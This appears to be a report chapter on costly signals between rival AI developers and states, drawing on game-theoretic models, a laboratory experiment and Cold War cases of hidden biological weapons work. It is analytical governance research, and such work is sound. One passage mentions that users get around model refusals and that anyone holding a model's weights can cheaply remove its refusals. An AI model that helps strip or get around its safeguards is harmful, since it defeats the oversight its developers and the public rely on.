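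Misjudging trust is as damaging as misjudging the stakes. A 30-week trial suits a trust level of 0.2 but is much too dangerous at 0.1, and a company cannot directly observe how much its competitor trusts it. The stakes are also hard to measure, because a few weeks of secret capability work might gain a company almost nothing or produce a decisive advance.

The companies could plan a longer sequence, for example by exchanging safety test results, then opening the records of one data centre to each other, and finally both limiting capability work. Sharing test results would give away little, so a hostile company would gladly do it to reach the later stages. Dividing the early stages into smaller ones would not help, because a company that fakes its way through the first stage can then cheat at any later one. At least one step before the largest commitment has to make a deceiver give up a real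 opportunity.

Kydd's players also see each other's moves, but a company may never learn what its competitor's agents were working on during the trial. If cheating stays hidden, a trial of any length proves nothing. The companies would do better with a limit that leaves a visible trace, such as metered power at a listed data centre, even if it covers less of the research.

The subject of the first step also matters. Kydd suggested that states might begin with a trade treaty and then move to a security treaty. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, objects that two states' goals may be compatible on trade but incompatible on security. He adds that a state with hostile aims has reason to obscure which of its goals explains its behaviour. An AI company that shares its methods for stopping jailbreaks shows that it wants fewer jailbreaks. But a company that hopes to drive its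 competitors out of business could want the same thing, so rivals learn little from the gesture about whether the sharing company's large alignment programme is really a capability programme.

### Too cheap or too dangerous

Offensive realists believe that states must assume the worst about one another because no higher authority will protect them if they guess wrong. They argue that a first step is rarely both safe enough for a peaceful government to take and risky enough to deter an aggressive one. A peaceful government that feels insecure will find a convincing gesture too dangerous. If the state is secure enough to make the gesture, an aggressive government can make it too and wait for a better moment to expand. Yoder and Haynes call this the Goldilocks problem.

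In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015), political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers have rarely shown meaningful restraint, because cutting their forces could leave them vulnerable and make them look irresolute. They also can't rely on defensive weapons to prove their good intentions. Delegates to the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree on which weapons were defensive, and great powers need both offensive and defensive weapons. Even a state that reads a rival's present intentions correctly cannot know what a new leader will want. Rosato's later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, extends the argument to pairs of states that historians often describe as trusting each other, including Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906.

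Rosato's point about weapons applies more strongly to AI research. Governments could count tanks even when they disagreed about the tanks' purpose, but automated researchers can switch from safety to capability work within hours.

In a 2005 book that Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd had already answered the claim that no suitable gesture exists, writing that honest states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". He reasoned that honest and hostile states lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only a hostile state gives up a gain by not exploiting the other side. An honest state is therefore always willing to take a slightly larger risk, so some first step is risky enough to deter a hostile state but not an honest one.

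This is a sound reply to the claim that rational states can never reassure each other. It does not show that governments can find the right step, and the table above suggests that they often won't. It also doesn't account for future changes of leadership, since the players in Kydd's model keep the same type in both rounds.

The model also includes only two players. Yoder points out that a state that disarms to reassure one rival may expose itself to others. An AI company that slows down for one competitor may likewise fall behind a third. Suppose either type loses an extra c times the first-round stakes in this way. The limits then become 2t/(1 + c) and 2t/(1 − 2t + c). If c is 1 and trust is 0.1, the workable range shifts from 0.20–0.25 to 0.100–0.111. A suitable step still exists, but the companies would have to judge its size to within about 10%.

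### Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes ran the game at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. Each session had 24 to 43 games, and the computer paired the players at random for each game. It assigned each player a type and showed both players the probability that the other was honest, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as much as the second.

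The payoffs followed the same pattern as in the table, but in dollars. After the first round, each player saw what the other had done, guessed the other's type and said how confident they were, from 50% to 100%. A correct guess earned $0.50. They then played the second round, in which an honest player earned $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for exploiting the other, $0.33 if both defected and nothing for cooperating alone. A hostile player earned $1 for exploiting the other and $0.67 if both cooperated.

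Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation. In 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that honest players will cooperate in the first round. In 14 of them it predicts that every pair of honest players will cooperate in the second.

The players' behaviour changed in the direction Kydd expected. Honest players cooperated about equally often when the first step was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and less often when it was larger. Hostile players cooperated much less often once the step rose from 0.2 to 0.4. As a result, honest players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the smallest step and nearly 85% at the largest. If about half of all players were honest, an honest player was less than one and a half times as likely as a hostile one to cooperate at the smallest step, but more than five times as likely at the largest.

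Players' stated trust rose more after a cooperative move when the first round was worth more. Pairs of honest players cooperated most often in the second round when the first step was medium-sized, because small steps gave little evidence of honesty and few honest players would risk the largest one.

Honest pairs cooperated much less than the model predicted. Across all levels of trust, they cooperated most after a first step of 0.6, when just over 40% of them cooperated in the second round. When each player had a two-thirds chance of being honest, the rate peaked at 54%, although the model predicts 100% for every size of first step. When the chance was one third, honest pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even with first steps between 0.4 and 1.

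Unfriendly play by others does not fully explain why honest players defected. Yoder and Haynes worked out when an honest player would have done better by cooperating in the first round, given how people in the experiment behaved. In those conditions, honest players still defected 43.4% of the time. At the highest level of trust and a step of 0.6, cooperating in the first round was worth $0.91 on average, and defecting was worth $0.65.

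Some players seem to have been too pessimistic. Yoder and Haynes looked at honest players in conditions where cooperating would have been in their interest and should have revealed each player's type. When the other player cooperated, honest players who had also cooperated raised their trust by 0.254 on average, while those who had defected raised it by only 0.189. The cooperators guessed the other player's type correctly 79% of the time and the defectors 65%. If cooperation had been perfect proof of a player's type, as it is in Kydd's separating equilibrium, trust would have risen by 0.33 to 0.67, depending on where it started.

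Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people assume the worst even when it costs them money, so offensive realism may describe real behaviour even though it fails as a theory of rational states. They accept that dislike of risk may have contributed. The players also stated their beliefs after making their first move, so some who had defected may have judged the other player harshly to justify it. However, the $0.50 for a correct guess gave them a reason to be accurate.

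Students playing for a dollar are a weak guide to how a government would respond to a competitor's AI programme. Policymakers may calculate more carefully, so the experiment may understate how well reassurance works. But unlike any AI company, the players knew the exact payoffs and the exact probability of facing an honest partner, and they saw every move. The experiment also never tested trust below one third, where the workable range is narrowest. If honest players struggled to cooperate with a range of 0.67 to 2, they would probably find it even harder with a range of 0.20 to 0.25.

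### The same signal, opposite conclusions

In Kydd's model, everyone who sees a signal interprets it the same way. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested that assumption in *The Price of Peace*, with two survey experiments on the American public's views of the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Costly signals had the most effect on people who needed reassurance least, so opinions moved further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's existing beliefs and look for faults in evidence that does not.

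This differs from ordinary disagreement. Suppose two officials watch a foreign AI company accept a costly limit. One initially puts the probability that the company is honest at 0.7, and the other at 0.2. If both think an honest company is four times as likely as a deceiver to accept the limit, Bayes' rule raises their estimates to 0.90 and 0.50, and the gap between them narrows from 0.5 to 0.4. But if the sceptic decides that a deceiver would have accepted the limit just as readily, the sceptic stays at 0.2 and the gap widens to 0.7.

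The sceptic may be reasonable, since a hidden data centre would defeat the limit. That depends on whether they would have dismissed the same evidence from a company they trusted. Senders can reduce such disputes by asking beforehand what evidence the rival's most doubtful officials would accept, although those officials have an incentive to ask for too much.

The effect on policy depends on who makes the decisions. If most decision-makers already lean towards restraint, a signal that persuades only them may be enough. If sceptics are in charge, the sender may make the full sacrifice the signal requires and change nothing. Officials may respond differently from members of the public, who had no intelligence reports to read and no responsibility for the outcome, but officials also have careers and past statements to defend.

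### Steps that a rival cannot exploit

A sender can avoid much of the calibration problem by choosing a first step that the other side can't exploit. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarises a recent argument by the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors that domestic policies often build trust between rival countries better than foreign policy actions such as arms reductions. A government's choices at home can reveal what it wants abroad without exposing it to exploitation.

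In Kydd's game, an honest player hesitates because it loses 1 if it cooperates alone. If the first step is instead a domestic reform that an honest government wants regardless of what its rival does, the government will carry it out however little it trusts the rival, so the size of the step has no upper limit. It still has a lower limit, because a hostile government can expect to gain 2t in the second round by being believed, and the reform must make it lose more than that. When trust t is 0.1, the loss has to exceed only 0.2, and it can be ten times as large without deterring an honest government.

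For example, a government might require its AI companies to report every large research programme to a national regulator, and protect employees who reveal unreported ones. A government that worries about losing control of its own companies would benefit from this law even if no other country copied it. If the government were planning a secret push for capability, the law would make that push harder to hide. The rival could see whether the law passed and whether the courts enforced it.

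The reform would carry some risk. Reporting rules may slow companies down, which would help foreign competitors. A government could also exempt its military programmes, which are the ones a rival state fears most.

A government's conduct at home is also less closely tied to its intentions abroad in AI than in many other policy areas. A government that represses its own citizens may well treat other countries badly, but strict regulation of AI companies might come from wanting reliable systems to use against a rival. Strict rules at home are good evidence that a government takes the dangers of AI seriously, but weaker evidence that it would give up a lead.

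## Why does the prospect of a decisive lead weaken most signals?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals and keep doing so. If a research effort might end in one, a deceiver could make almost any sacrifice along the way and still come out ahead. Patell and Guest study this problem for a US promise not to use such a lead to threaten other states' survival. They want to prevent a war in which a frightened adversary attacks before the United States gains the lead.

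Patell and Guest's sender promises not to exploit a decisive lead that it may be seeking openly, whereas a sender that makes a safety research claim denies seeking a lead at all. But much safety research also improves capability, so an honest programme could give its sender a lead it never sought, and the rival would then depend on the promise that Patell and Guest describe. A deceiver that hides capability work behind a safety research claim may also want the same prize as their aggressive state. Their reasoning about costs therefore also applies whenever a rival thinks the research could produce a decisive lead.

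### A signalling game with a decisive prize

Patell and Guest's appendices turn Fearon's model of threats into a model of promises between two states. The sender knows whether it is honest or deceiving, and it chooses a signal. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the sender gains a decisive lead and decides whether to exploit it. The payoffs, before subtracting any cost of signalling, are as follows.

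| Outcome | Honest sender | Deceiver | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −c | −c | −c |
| The sender gains the lead and exploits it | 0 | V_D | −V_B |
| The sender gains the lead and does not exploit it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each side would lose c in a war, and the rival would lose a larger amount, V_B, if it were exploited. Suppose that c is 10 and that a deceiver's gain from exploiting its lead, V_D, is 90. An honest sender then gains 10 from a calm rival because it avoids a war. A deceiver gains 100 because it avoids the war and also exploits its lead.

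An honest sender would accept up to 10 in sunk costs to keep the rival calm, but a deceiver would accept up to 100, so it would match any sunk cost the honest sender would accept. Patell and Guest prove that this holds as long as exploitation has any value to the deceiver.

A penalty on exploitation works differently, because an honest sender never incurs it. A deceiver that keeps its promise still avoids the war, so it keeps 10 of its 100. If the penalty is above 90, exploiting its lead would leave the deceiver with less than 10, so it does better by keeping its promise. In general, the penalty must at least equal V_D.

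Honest and deceptive senders would both accept such a penalty, so accepting it does not reveal which type the sender is. If a rival's trust in the sender was 0.3 before, it is still 0.3. The rival can stay calm only because the penalty would make a deceiver behave as an honest sender does. If the penalty later lapses or loses its force, the rival will have learned nothing in the meantime to reassure it.

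The promise separates honest senders from deceivers only in a special case. A deceiver might fear that if it leaves its lead unused, the rival will catch up and become dangerous. If it expects to lose at least 10 this way, the amount it would lose in a war, and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100, it would rather fight now than make the promise, so only honest senders make it. A smaller expected loss doesn't separate the two and raises the penalty needed to hold the deceiver to its promise. If the deceiver expects to lose 5, that penalty rises from 90 to 95.

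A false safety research claim calls for an even larger penalty, because secret capability work, unlike a threat to a country's survival, may go unnoticed. If inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of honest senders, as in the earlier example of deposits, an honest sender that gains 10 from a calm rival will risk a penalty of at most 200. For that penalty to deter a deceiver with a prize of 100, the inspectors must catch more than half of deceivers, compared with only 7.5% when the prize was 15.

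### Costs that shrink and leaders who change

The penalty has to be worth 90 to the sender when it could exploit its lead, which may be years after it made the promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A financial penalty that would hurt a government today may be trivial to one whose economy AI has transformed, and a state that no longer needs its trading partners has little reason to fear angering them.

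The same problem weakens evidence from good behaviour. Yoder argues that a rising state with hostile aims will often cooperate while it is weak, because open hostility would provoke opposition and endanger its rise. In the early 2000s, for example, American observers could not tell whether China's cooperation reflected its aims or its weak position, since a China with hostile aims would also have cooperated. A developer's good behaviour is similarly hard to interpret while it needs investors, customers and a government's goodwill.

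Whether a sacrifice deters a deceiver also depends on how far ahead the deceiver looks. A prize of 100 five years away is worth about 62 today to a deceiver that discounts the future by 10% a year, but only about 19 to one that discounts it by 40%. A sacrifice of 30 would deter only the second. *A Question of Costliness* (Haynes, 2019) shows that a rival has more trouble interpreting signals when it is unsure of the sender's time horizon as well as its aims.

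The second difficulty Patell and Guest identify, the type shift problem, is that the sender may change. Elections and appointments bring in new leaders, and the same leaders may want different things once dominance is possible. No official has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how an official would use one.

In the game, suppose an honest sender has a probability p of turning aggressive before the lead arrives. The rival will hold back only if the expected loss from waiting is no larger than the cost of war:

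$$pV_B \le c, \quad \text{which means} \quad p \le \frac{c}{V_B}$$

If the rival would lose 10 units in a war and 200 if exploited, it can tolerate at most a 5% chance that the sender changes. If that chance is 2% a year, the rival can wait two years for the lead to arrive, but not three.

Patell and Guest present this as a way for the penalty to fail, but the formula assumes that a sender that turns aggressive will exploit its lead. A penalty of at least V_D would therefore deter that sender too, whenever its new leaders took office. A change of aims defeats the penalty only if the new leaders value exploitation more than the people who set the penalty expected. It does much more damage to signals that work by revealing what the present leaders want.

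A company can also change type, through a new board, a sale or pressure from its government. A rival state may not even distinguish between the company and its government. Patell and Guest quote research by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Such a rival would trust a company's safety research claim only as far as it trusted the intentions of the government that could take over the company's work.

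### What the four kinds of cost can do

Installment costs, like sunk costs, fail as signals because they do not make exploiting a lead any less attractive. Spending on safety research has the same weakness. Patell and Guest point out that developers and governments already want AI systems to follow their model specifications, the documents that set out how a system should behave. Paying researchers to work on this therefore signals little unless it comes with a public promise of restraint. An aggressive state needs controllable AI at least as much as a restrained one does, so a large alignment budget is weak evidence that a state would give up a lead.

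Reputation, the usual form of tied hands, makes exploitation less attractive, but probably not by enough. Voters may not punish a breach. States hold one another to account through repeated dealings, as Patell and Guest note, but a state with a decisive lead might no longer need those dealings. Yoder adds that allies can punish a broken promise only if they matter to the sender, have somewhere else to turn and disapprove of the breach. An ally that fears the same rival may welcome the breach.

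Reputation still has some value. A state might prefer to outgrow its rivals and keep the world's respect rather than rule them by force. If that preference is worth 20 to the deceiver in the example, another penalty has to supply only the remaining 70.

Governments can also try to make breaking a commitment carry greater consequences at home. Patell and Guest suggest giving the US Congress more say over first strikes (attacks designed to prevent retaliation). The legislation would need careful wording, because a 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, while an attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Patell and Guest also propose closer congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, although announcing this could alarm adversaries by suggesting that such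 weapons are on the way.

Recoverable deposits work better in principle, because they don't rely on anyone's disapproval. In Patell and Guest's game, a deposit must meet the same threshold as a penalty, V_D, and an honest sender that keeps the peace recovers all of it. But the sender also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, so it must be confident that the deposit will convince the rival.

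### Putting the deposit out of reach

Under an escrow arrangement, an independent third party holds the deposit. If the third party returns it on a fixed date, a deceiver can wait until then and exploit its lead the day after. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips, which a state could leave in escrow indefinitely and still use. The United States could house many of its chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

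A state could run the agents doing its claimed safety research on such chips, and the host could disconnect them if it found capability work. But the host would still have to find out what the chips were computing, and the state might do its capability work on other chips at home.

It is also hard to decide how much to deposit. If a state deposits assets worth 1% of its national income and AI makes its economy grow by 30% a year, the same assets will equal about 0.27% of its income five years later. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive government may be more than any government could get approved.

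The state might also use its new power to take the deposit back. The holder could reduce this risk by destroying the deposit as soon as the state attacks anyone. To recover the deposit, the state would then have to attack its main target and the holder at the same time.

Two companies could set up an escrow more easily, since courts could enforce it against either one. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If its managers expect a decisive lead to be worth more than the whole company, no deposit they could raise would be large enough.

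An automatic penalty doesn't need the third party. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centres when sensors detect a first strike. They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, UN sanctions returned after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. No vote was needed to restore the sanctions, but governments still had to enforce them.

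A mechanism that punishes without human approval can be set off by mistake or by fraud. An adversary could forge evidence of a first strike to trigger a switch that shuts down American data centres. The United States could keep the power to override the switch, but then an aggressive government could override it too. A government could also build new AI systems that the switch does not control. For a safety research claim, the trigger would have to be secret capability work, which would be much harder to detect with sensors than an attack.

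### Making exploitation impossible

A sender could make itself unable to exploit its lead, rather than relying on punishment to deter exploitation. Patell and Guest call such steps foreclosure guarantees. They address an older puzzle about rising powers. Powell's *War as a commitment problem* (2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A declining state may attack even if it knows exactly what its rival wants today, because the rival cannot bind itself now to act moderately once it is stronger.

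Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state does not give up some of its future strength. In his model, two states divide a territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. If they can bargain over both, they never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. He cites demilitarised zones and the 1987 treaty that limited American and Soviet missiles as agreements of this kind.

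Chadefaux identifies several reasons why such a bargain may fail in practice, including third parties, domestic politics and resources that may serve several purposes. The last problem is especially serious for AI. A state can withdraw missiles without giving up its factories, but the research capacity that could produce a decisive lead is also what a government wants for medicine, industry and safety.

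Patell and Guest consider two kinds of guarantee about AI systems: that they lack dangerous capabilities, or that they would refuse to use them even if their own government asked. Neither kind is available yet. Users regularly get models to do things that developers trained them to refuse, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove many such refusals. A rival would need proof that the known systems have these limits and that no secret systems exist. It would also worry that a restricted system could help build an unrestricted successor, or invent a technology that the state could exploit without any AI.

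The equivalent for a safety research claim would be automated researchers that refuse to do capability work. But a system that refused every task that might improve capability would also refuse much alignment research. If it accepted those tasks, a deceiver could use it for capability work.

A guarantee might instead apply to weapons. Active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, would fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up a large share of the sender's arsenal and neither side could fool them about whether an attack had begun. Patell and Guest think a simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace, might be easier to agree on, since the weapon only has to detect its own location.

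They accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree today to escrow, automatic penalties or active shields. They also say it is far from obvious that the country should agree, because these measures would surrender part of its sovereignty. All three are options for a future in which the danger of war is much more pressing.

### When partial reassurance is enough

The game assumes that the sender will certainly gain a decisive lead, but a real rival has reasons to doubt this. To dominate a nuclear-armed state, the sender would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which may be impossible even with very advanced AI. Another country might gain the lead first. The lead might also be temporary, in which case a promise has to hold only until the rival catches up.

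These doubts make the sender's task much easier. With the earlier figures, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 5%. If the sender were certain to gain a decisive lead, the rival would have to be convinced that the chance of the sender exploiting that lead was at most 5%. But suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive lead is possible and, if it is, a 40% chance that this sender will get it. The rival will then hold back as long as it thinks the chance that the sender would exploit the lead is at most 25%. If the rival also expects any lead to be brief, so that it would lose 100 instead of 200 if the sender exploited the lead, the limit rises to 50%.

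Several imperfect measures might achieve that much, so Patell and Guest consider restraint worth pursuing despite the results of their game. But the rival's doubts may not last. Patell and Guest expect governments to worry more about the threat as AI progresses, even if nobody can establish whether a decisive lead is possible.

Partial reassurance is also better at preventing a war than at preventing a race. War is so destructive that a rival will accept some risk to avoid it, but abandoning a testing schedule does the rival far less harm. If abandoning the schedule meant a loss of only 2 and would avert a loss of 200, the rival would do it once the chance of exploitation passed 1%. With the same doubts about the lead, it would keep to the schedule only if it thought the chance that the sender would exploit a lead was 5% or less. A safety research claim that is credible enough to prevent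 an attack may therefore still fail to stop a rival from cutting corners.

### A larger final prize needs a larger first step

A decisive lead also changes the arithmetic of reassurance in stages. In the two-round game that Yoder and Haynes tested, a hostile player gained 2 by exploiting an honest partner in the final round. Call this prize X, let t be the level of trust, and let α be the size of the first step, as before. A hostile player will reveal itself at once, and not fake cooperation, only if

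$$2\alpha t \ \ge\ \alpha(2t-1) + tX, \quad \text{which means} \quad \alpha \ge tX$$

The smallest first step that works therefore grows in proportion to the final prize, X. The largest first step an honest player will risk stays at 2t/(1 − 2t), because the prize is worth nothing to that player. Once X exceeds 2/(1 − 2t), no first step can separate the two types.

| Prior trust (t) | Largest first step an honest player will take | Largest final prize (X) for which some step works |
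|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 9.00 | 20.0 |
| 0.4 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.50 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Kydd's conclusion that a suitable step always exists depends on the prize staying at 2. In the trial period for two AI companies, a trust of 0.2 allowed a trial of 21 to 35 weeks. If the final prize rises to 3, only a trial of about 31 to 35 weeks works. At 4, no trial works, because it would take at least 42 weeks to expose a hostile company and an honest one would still not risk more than 35. If the prize is ten times what an honest player gains from cooperation, as in the example of 100 and 10, trust has to be at least 0.45 and the first step has to be nine times as large as the final one.

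The rival can help by making deception less rewarding. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a declining state that responds to a rising one with limited containment short of war. A hostile rising state then gains less from pretending to be friendly, because it will face some opposition either way. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, similarly argue that the ability to impose moderate costs can make assurances more credible.

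If one of the two companies keeps a modest capability programme running during and after the trial, and this reduces a hostile competitor's final prize from 4 to 3, a trial of 31 to 35 weeks becomes useful again. The programme must take little away from an honest competitor, because otherwise that competitor would accept less risk at the start. The companies would also have to agree on the programme's size beforehand, or each might mistake the other's precaution for deception.

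## What happened when rivals signalled about other dual-use research?

During the Cold War, governments made claims similar to the safety research claim about their own dangerous research, and defectors, inspectors and archives have since revealed which were true. In all these cases, both the sender and the rival are states. Biological weapons research is the closest to AI research because defensive and offensive work look alike. For example, to test a vaccine against an airborne microbe, researchers need a supply of the microbe and a chamber for spraying it at animals.

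### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. It included a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air test site at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah (Tucker and Mahan, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, 2009). The biologist Matthew Meselson told PBS that the United States had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these weapons and employed thousands of technical staff. Between 1970 and 1972, the United States destroyed its stocks while American and foreign journalists watched.

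A country that meant to deceive its rivals could also have done all this. It would have lost its stockpile but kept its scientists and their knowledge, and it could have secretly continued the research through contracts with universities and drug companies. Giving up the stockpile was also a modest sacrifice for a country with nuclear weapons, since American officials had concluded that biological weapons were not militarily useful. Destroying them was therefore good evidence that the United States did not plan to use them soon, but weak evidence that it had stopped the research.

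In August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by the health minister Boris Petrovsky, toured former US Army weapons buildings that were due to become cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews that Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg held with former Soviet weapons scientists. All of the scientists had attended KGB briefings where they heard that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. According to the Soviet theory, the Americans had moved the work into universities and private companies, so opening more Army buildings could not have disproved it.

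It is unclear how many senior officials believed the theory. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth but may not have passed it on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals win funding. Two influential men also had their own reasons to want a bigger programme. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering and knew that the leadership would fund weapons more readily than medicines. General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing weapons programme and had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless. The Soviet records remain secret, and the scientists Zilinskas interviewed were too junior to know the leaders' reasons, so his account of motives is partly a reconstruction.

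American intelligence made the doubts worse by undermining a true statement from another part of the government. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general who secretly worked for the United States, gave Moscow false reports of a hidden American biological weapons programme. Soviet leaders stepped up their own work in January 1973, at about the time these reports arrived. A secret edict had already ordered the expansion in 1971, so the reports probably reinforced the decision rather than caused it.

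Nixon's decision may still have had some effect in Moscow. Zilinskas suggests it might have strengthened the Soviet officers who saw no need for biological weapons. If so, it reinforced their view that the weapons were not worth having, which they could hold without trusting the United States.

### A weapons programme behind civilian institutes

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspections, so a state that planned to cheat could sign it as easily as one that planned to comply. The Soviet leadership was already building what became by far the world's largest biological weapons programme.

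Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines. Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes in *Biohazard* a network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had a large, genuine industry that grew microbes to make drugs and food supplements, which gave Biopreparat's fermenters and laboratories an innocent explanation.

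Friendly contact between scientists did not expose the programme. On 6 October 1989, a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences met Soviet colleagues at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons. Ovchinnikov had once directed the institute, and its current director has said that it was one of the main institutes to carry out three decrees on what he calls biosecurity. Zilinskas treats these decrees as part of the weapons programme.

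Western governments had been suspicious since a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. The outbreak killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The suspicion hardened only in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme.

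Even then, the Soviet government kept up the deception. Internal documents in Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show officials arguing about it. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the United States. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict every earlier statement that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. In May, a senior official sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another, and even to their president.

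This complicates the idea of a sender with a single type. A leader may repeat a false claim in good faith because the people running the research have misled him. A government that decides to be honest must also admit that it lied, and that admission is more damaging the longer the lie has lasted.

### Sixteen visits

Under American and British pressure, Gorbachev agreed to let specialists from both countries visit Biopreparat. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia, Britain and the United States formalized the visits in the Trilateral Agreement of September 1992. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

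| Date | Visitors | Sites | What the visitors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Four Biopreparat institutes, including Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad | Hosts at Obolensk closed off plague laboratories and spray-test chambers, citing quarantine; senior officials at Koltsovo contradicted staff who had admitted to smallpox research |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Three former weapons sites and a vaccine contractor in the United States | Decaying bunkers and derelict weapons-filling lines, which the visitors called a mothballed capability |
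| October 1993 and January 1994 | American and British | Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk, and Obolensk again | At the first three, signs of past weapons work such as hardened production buildings and space for filling lines |
| February and March 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites and an animal disease laboratory in the United States; Evans Medical in Liverpool | A disused 1940s weapons plant at one Pfizer site; no banned work at Evans Medical |

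The first visits required long negotiations, which gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Leningrad, for example, the hosts said enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. The visiting team had at most 15 members, including interpreters, and could not study documents.

The visitors still learned a good deal, because Pasechnik had told them where to go and what to look for. Without him, they might easily have missed the evidence. If, hypothetically, four of forty sites held clear evidence of weapons work, visitors who picked seven sites at random would miss all four about 45% of the time.

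Kelly worked for one of the governments making the accusations, so he was not neutral. But Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, later defected and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors. President Boris Yeltsin also admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, though Russia has denied it again since Vladimir Putin came to power. The West had therefore been right about the past violations, but the visits never established whether Russia had stopped.

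The arrangement stalled for several reasons. Russia never let the visitors into its military biological institutes, which Kelly considers the core of the programme. It also defined each site by legal ownership, so at Berdsk and Omutninsk, where other suspicious organisations shared the grounds, the visitors could enter the neighbouring buildings only by giving up a visit elsewhere. In October 1994 Russia finally gave a presentation on its past weapons work, but the presentation fell far short of what the Americans and British had expected.

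Russia demanded return visits, and Pfizer, which feared for its trade secrets, let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. According to Kelly, the drug industry's anger was one reason the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention in 2001. By the mid-1990s, Western leaders also had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. Russia's foreign minister sent a last letter on the subject in April 1996, and the United States did not reply.

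In principle, admitting inspectors should hurt a deceiver far more than an honest state. Here the deceiver could limit the harm by keeping inspectors out of some areas, and it could point out that honest companies also wanted to protect secrets. Evans Medical could clear its name more easily because the allegation against it was narrow. The Russians suspected the company of making anthrax, when in fact it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, and it could disprove the allegation by opening one factory.

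### The test moratorium

Nuclear tests are easier to observe than biological research, because distant instruments can record the seismic waves from an underground explosion. On 6 August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons. He extended the moratorium four times, and it ran out on 1 January 1987.

The Soviet Union gave something up by observing the moratorium, since the United States went on testing. In late December 1985, American scientists in Nevada exploded a device designed to turn a nuclear blast into a missile-destroying beam of X-rays. But a government that only wanted good publicity could also have paused, especially if it had no urgent tests to run, and it could have started again whenever it liked. Time magazine called the moratorium "rather self-serving" and reported that the Reagan administration regarded it as propaganda.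 In August 1986, FBIS (1986), a US government service that analysed foreign broadcasts, judged that Gorbachev had designed the latest extension mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in the West.

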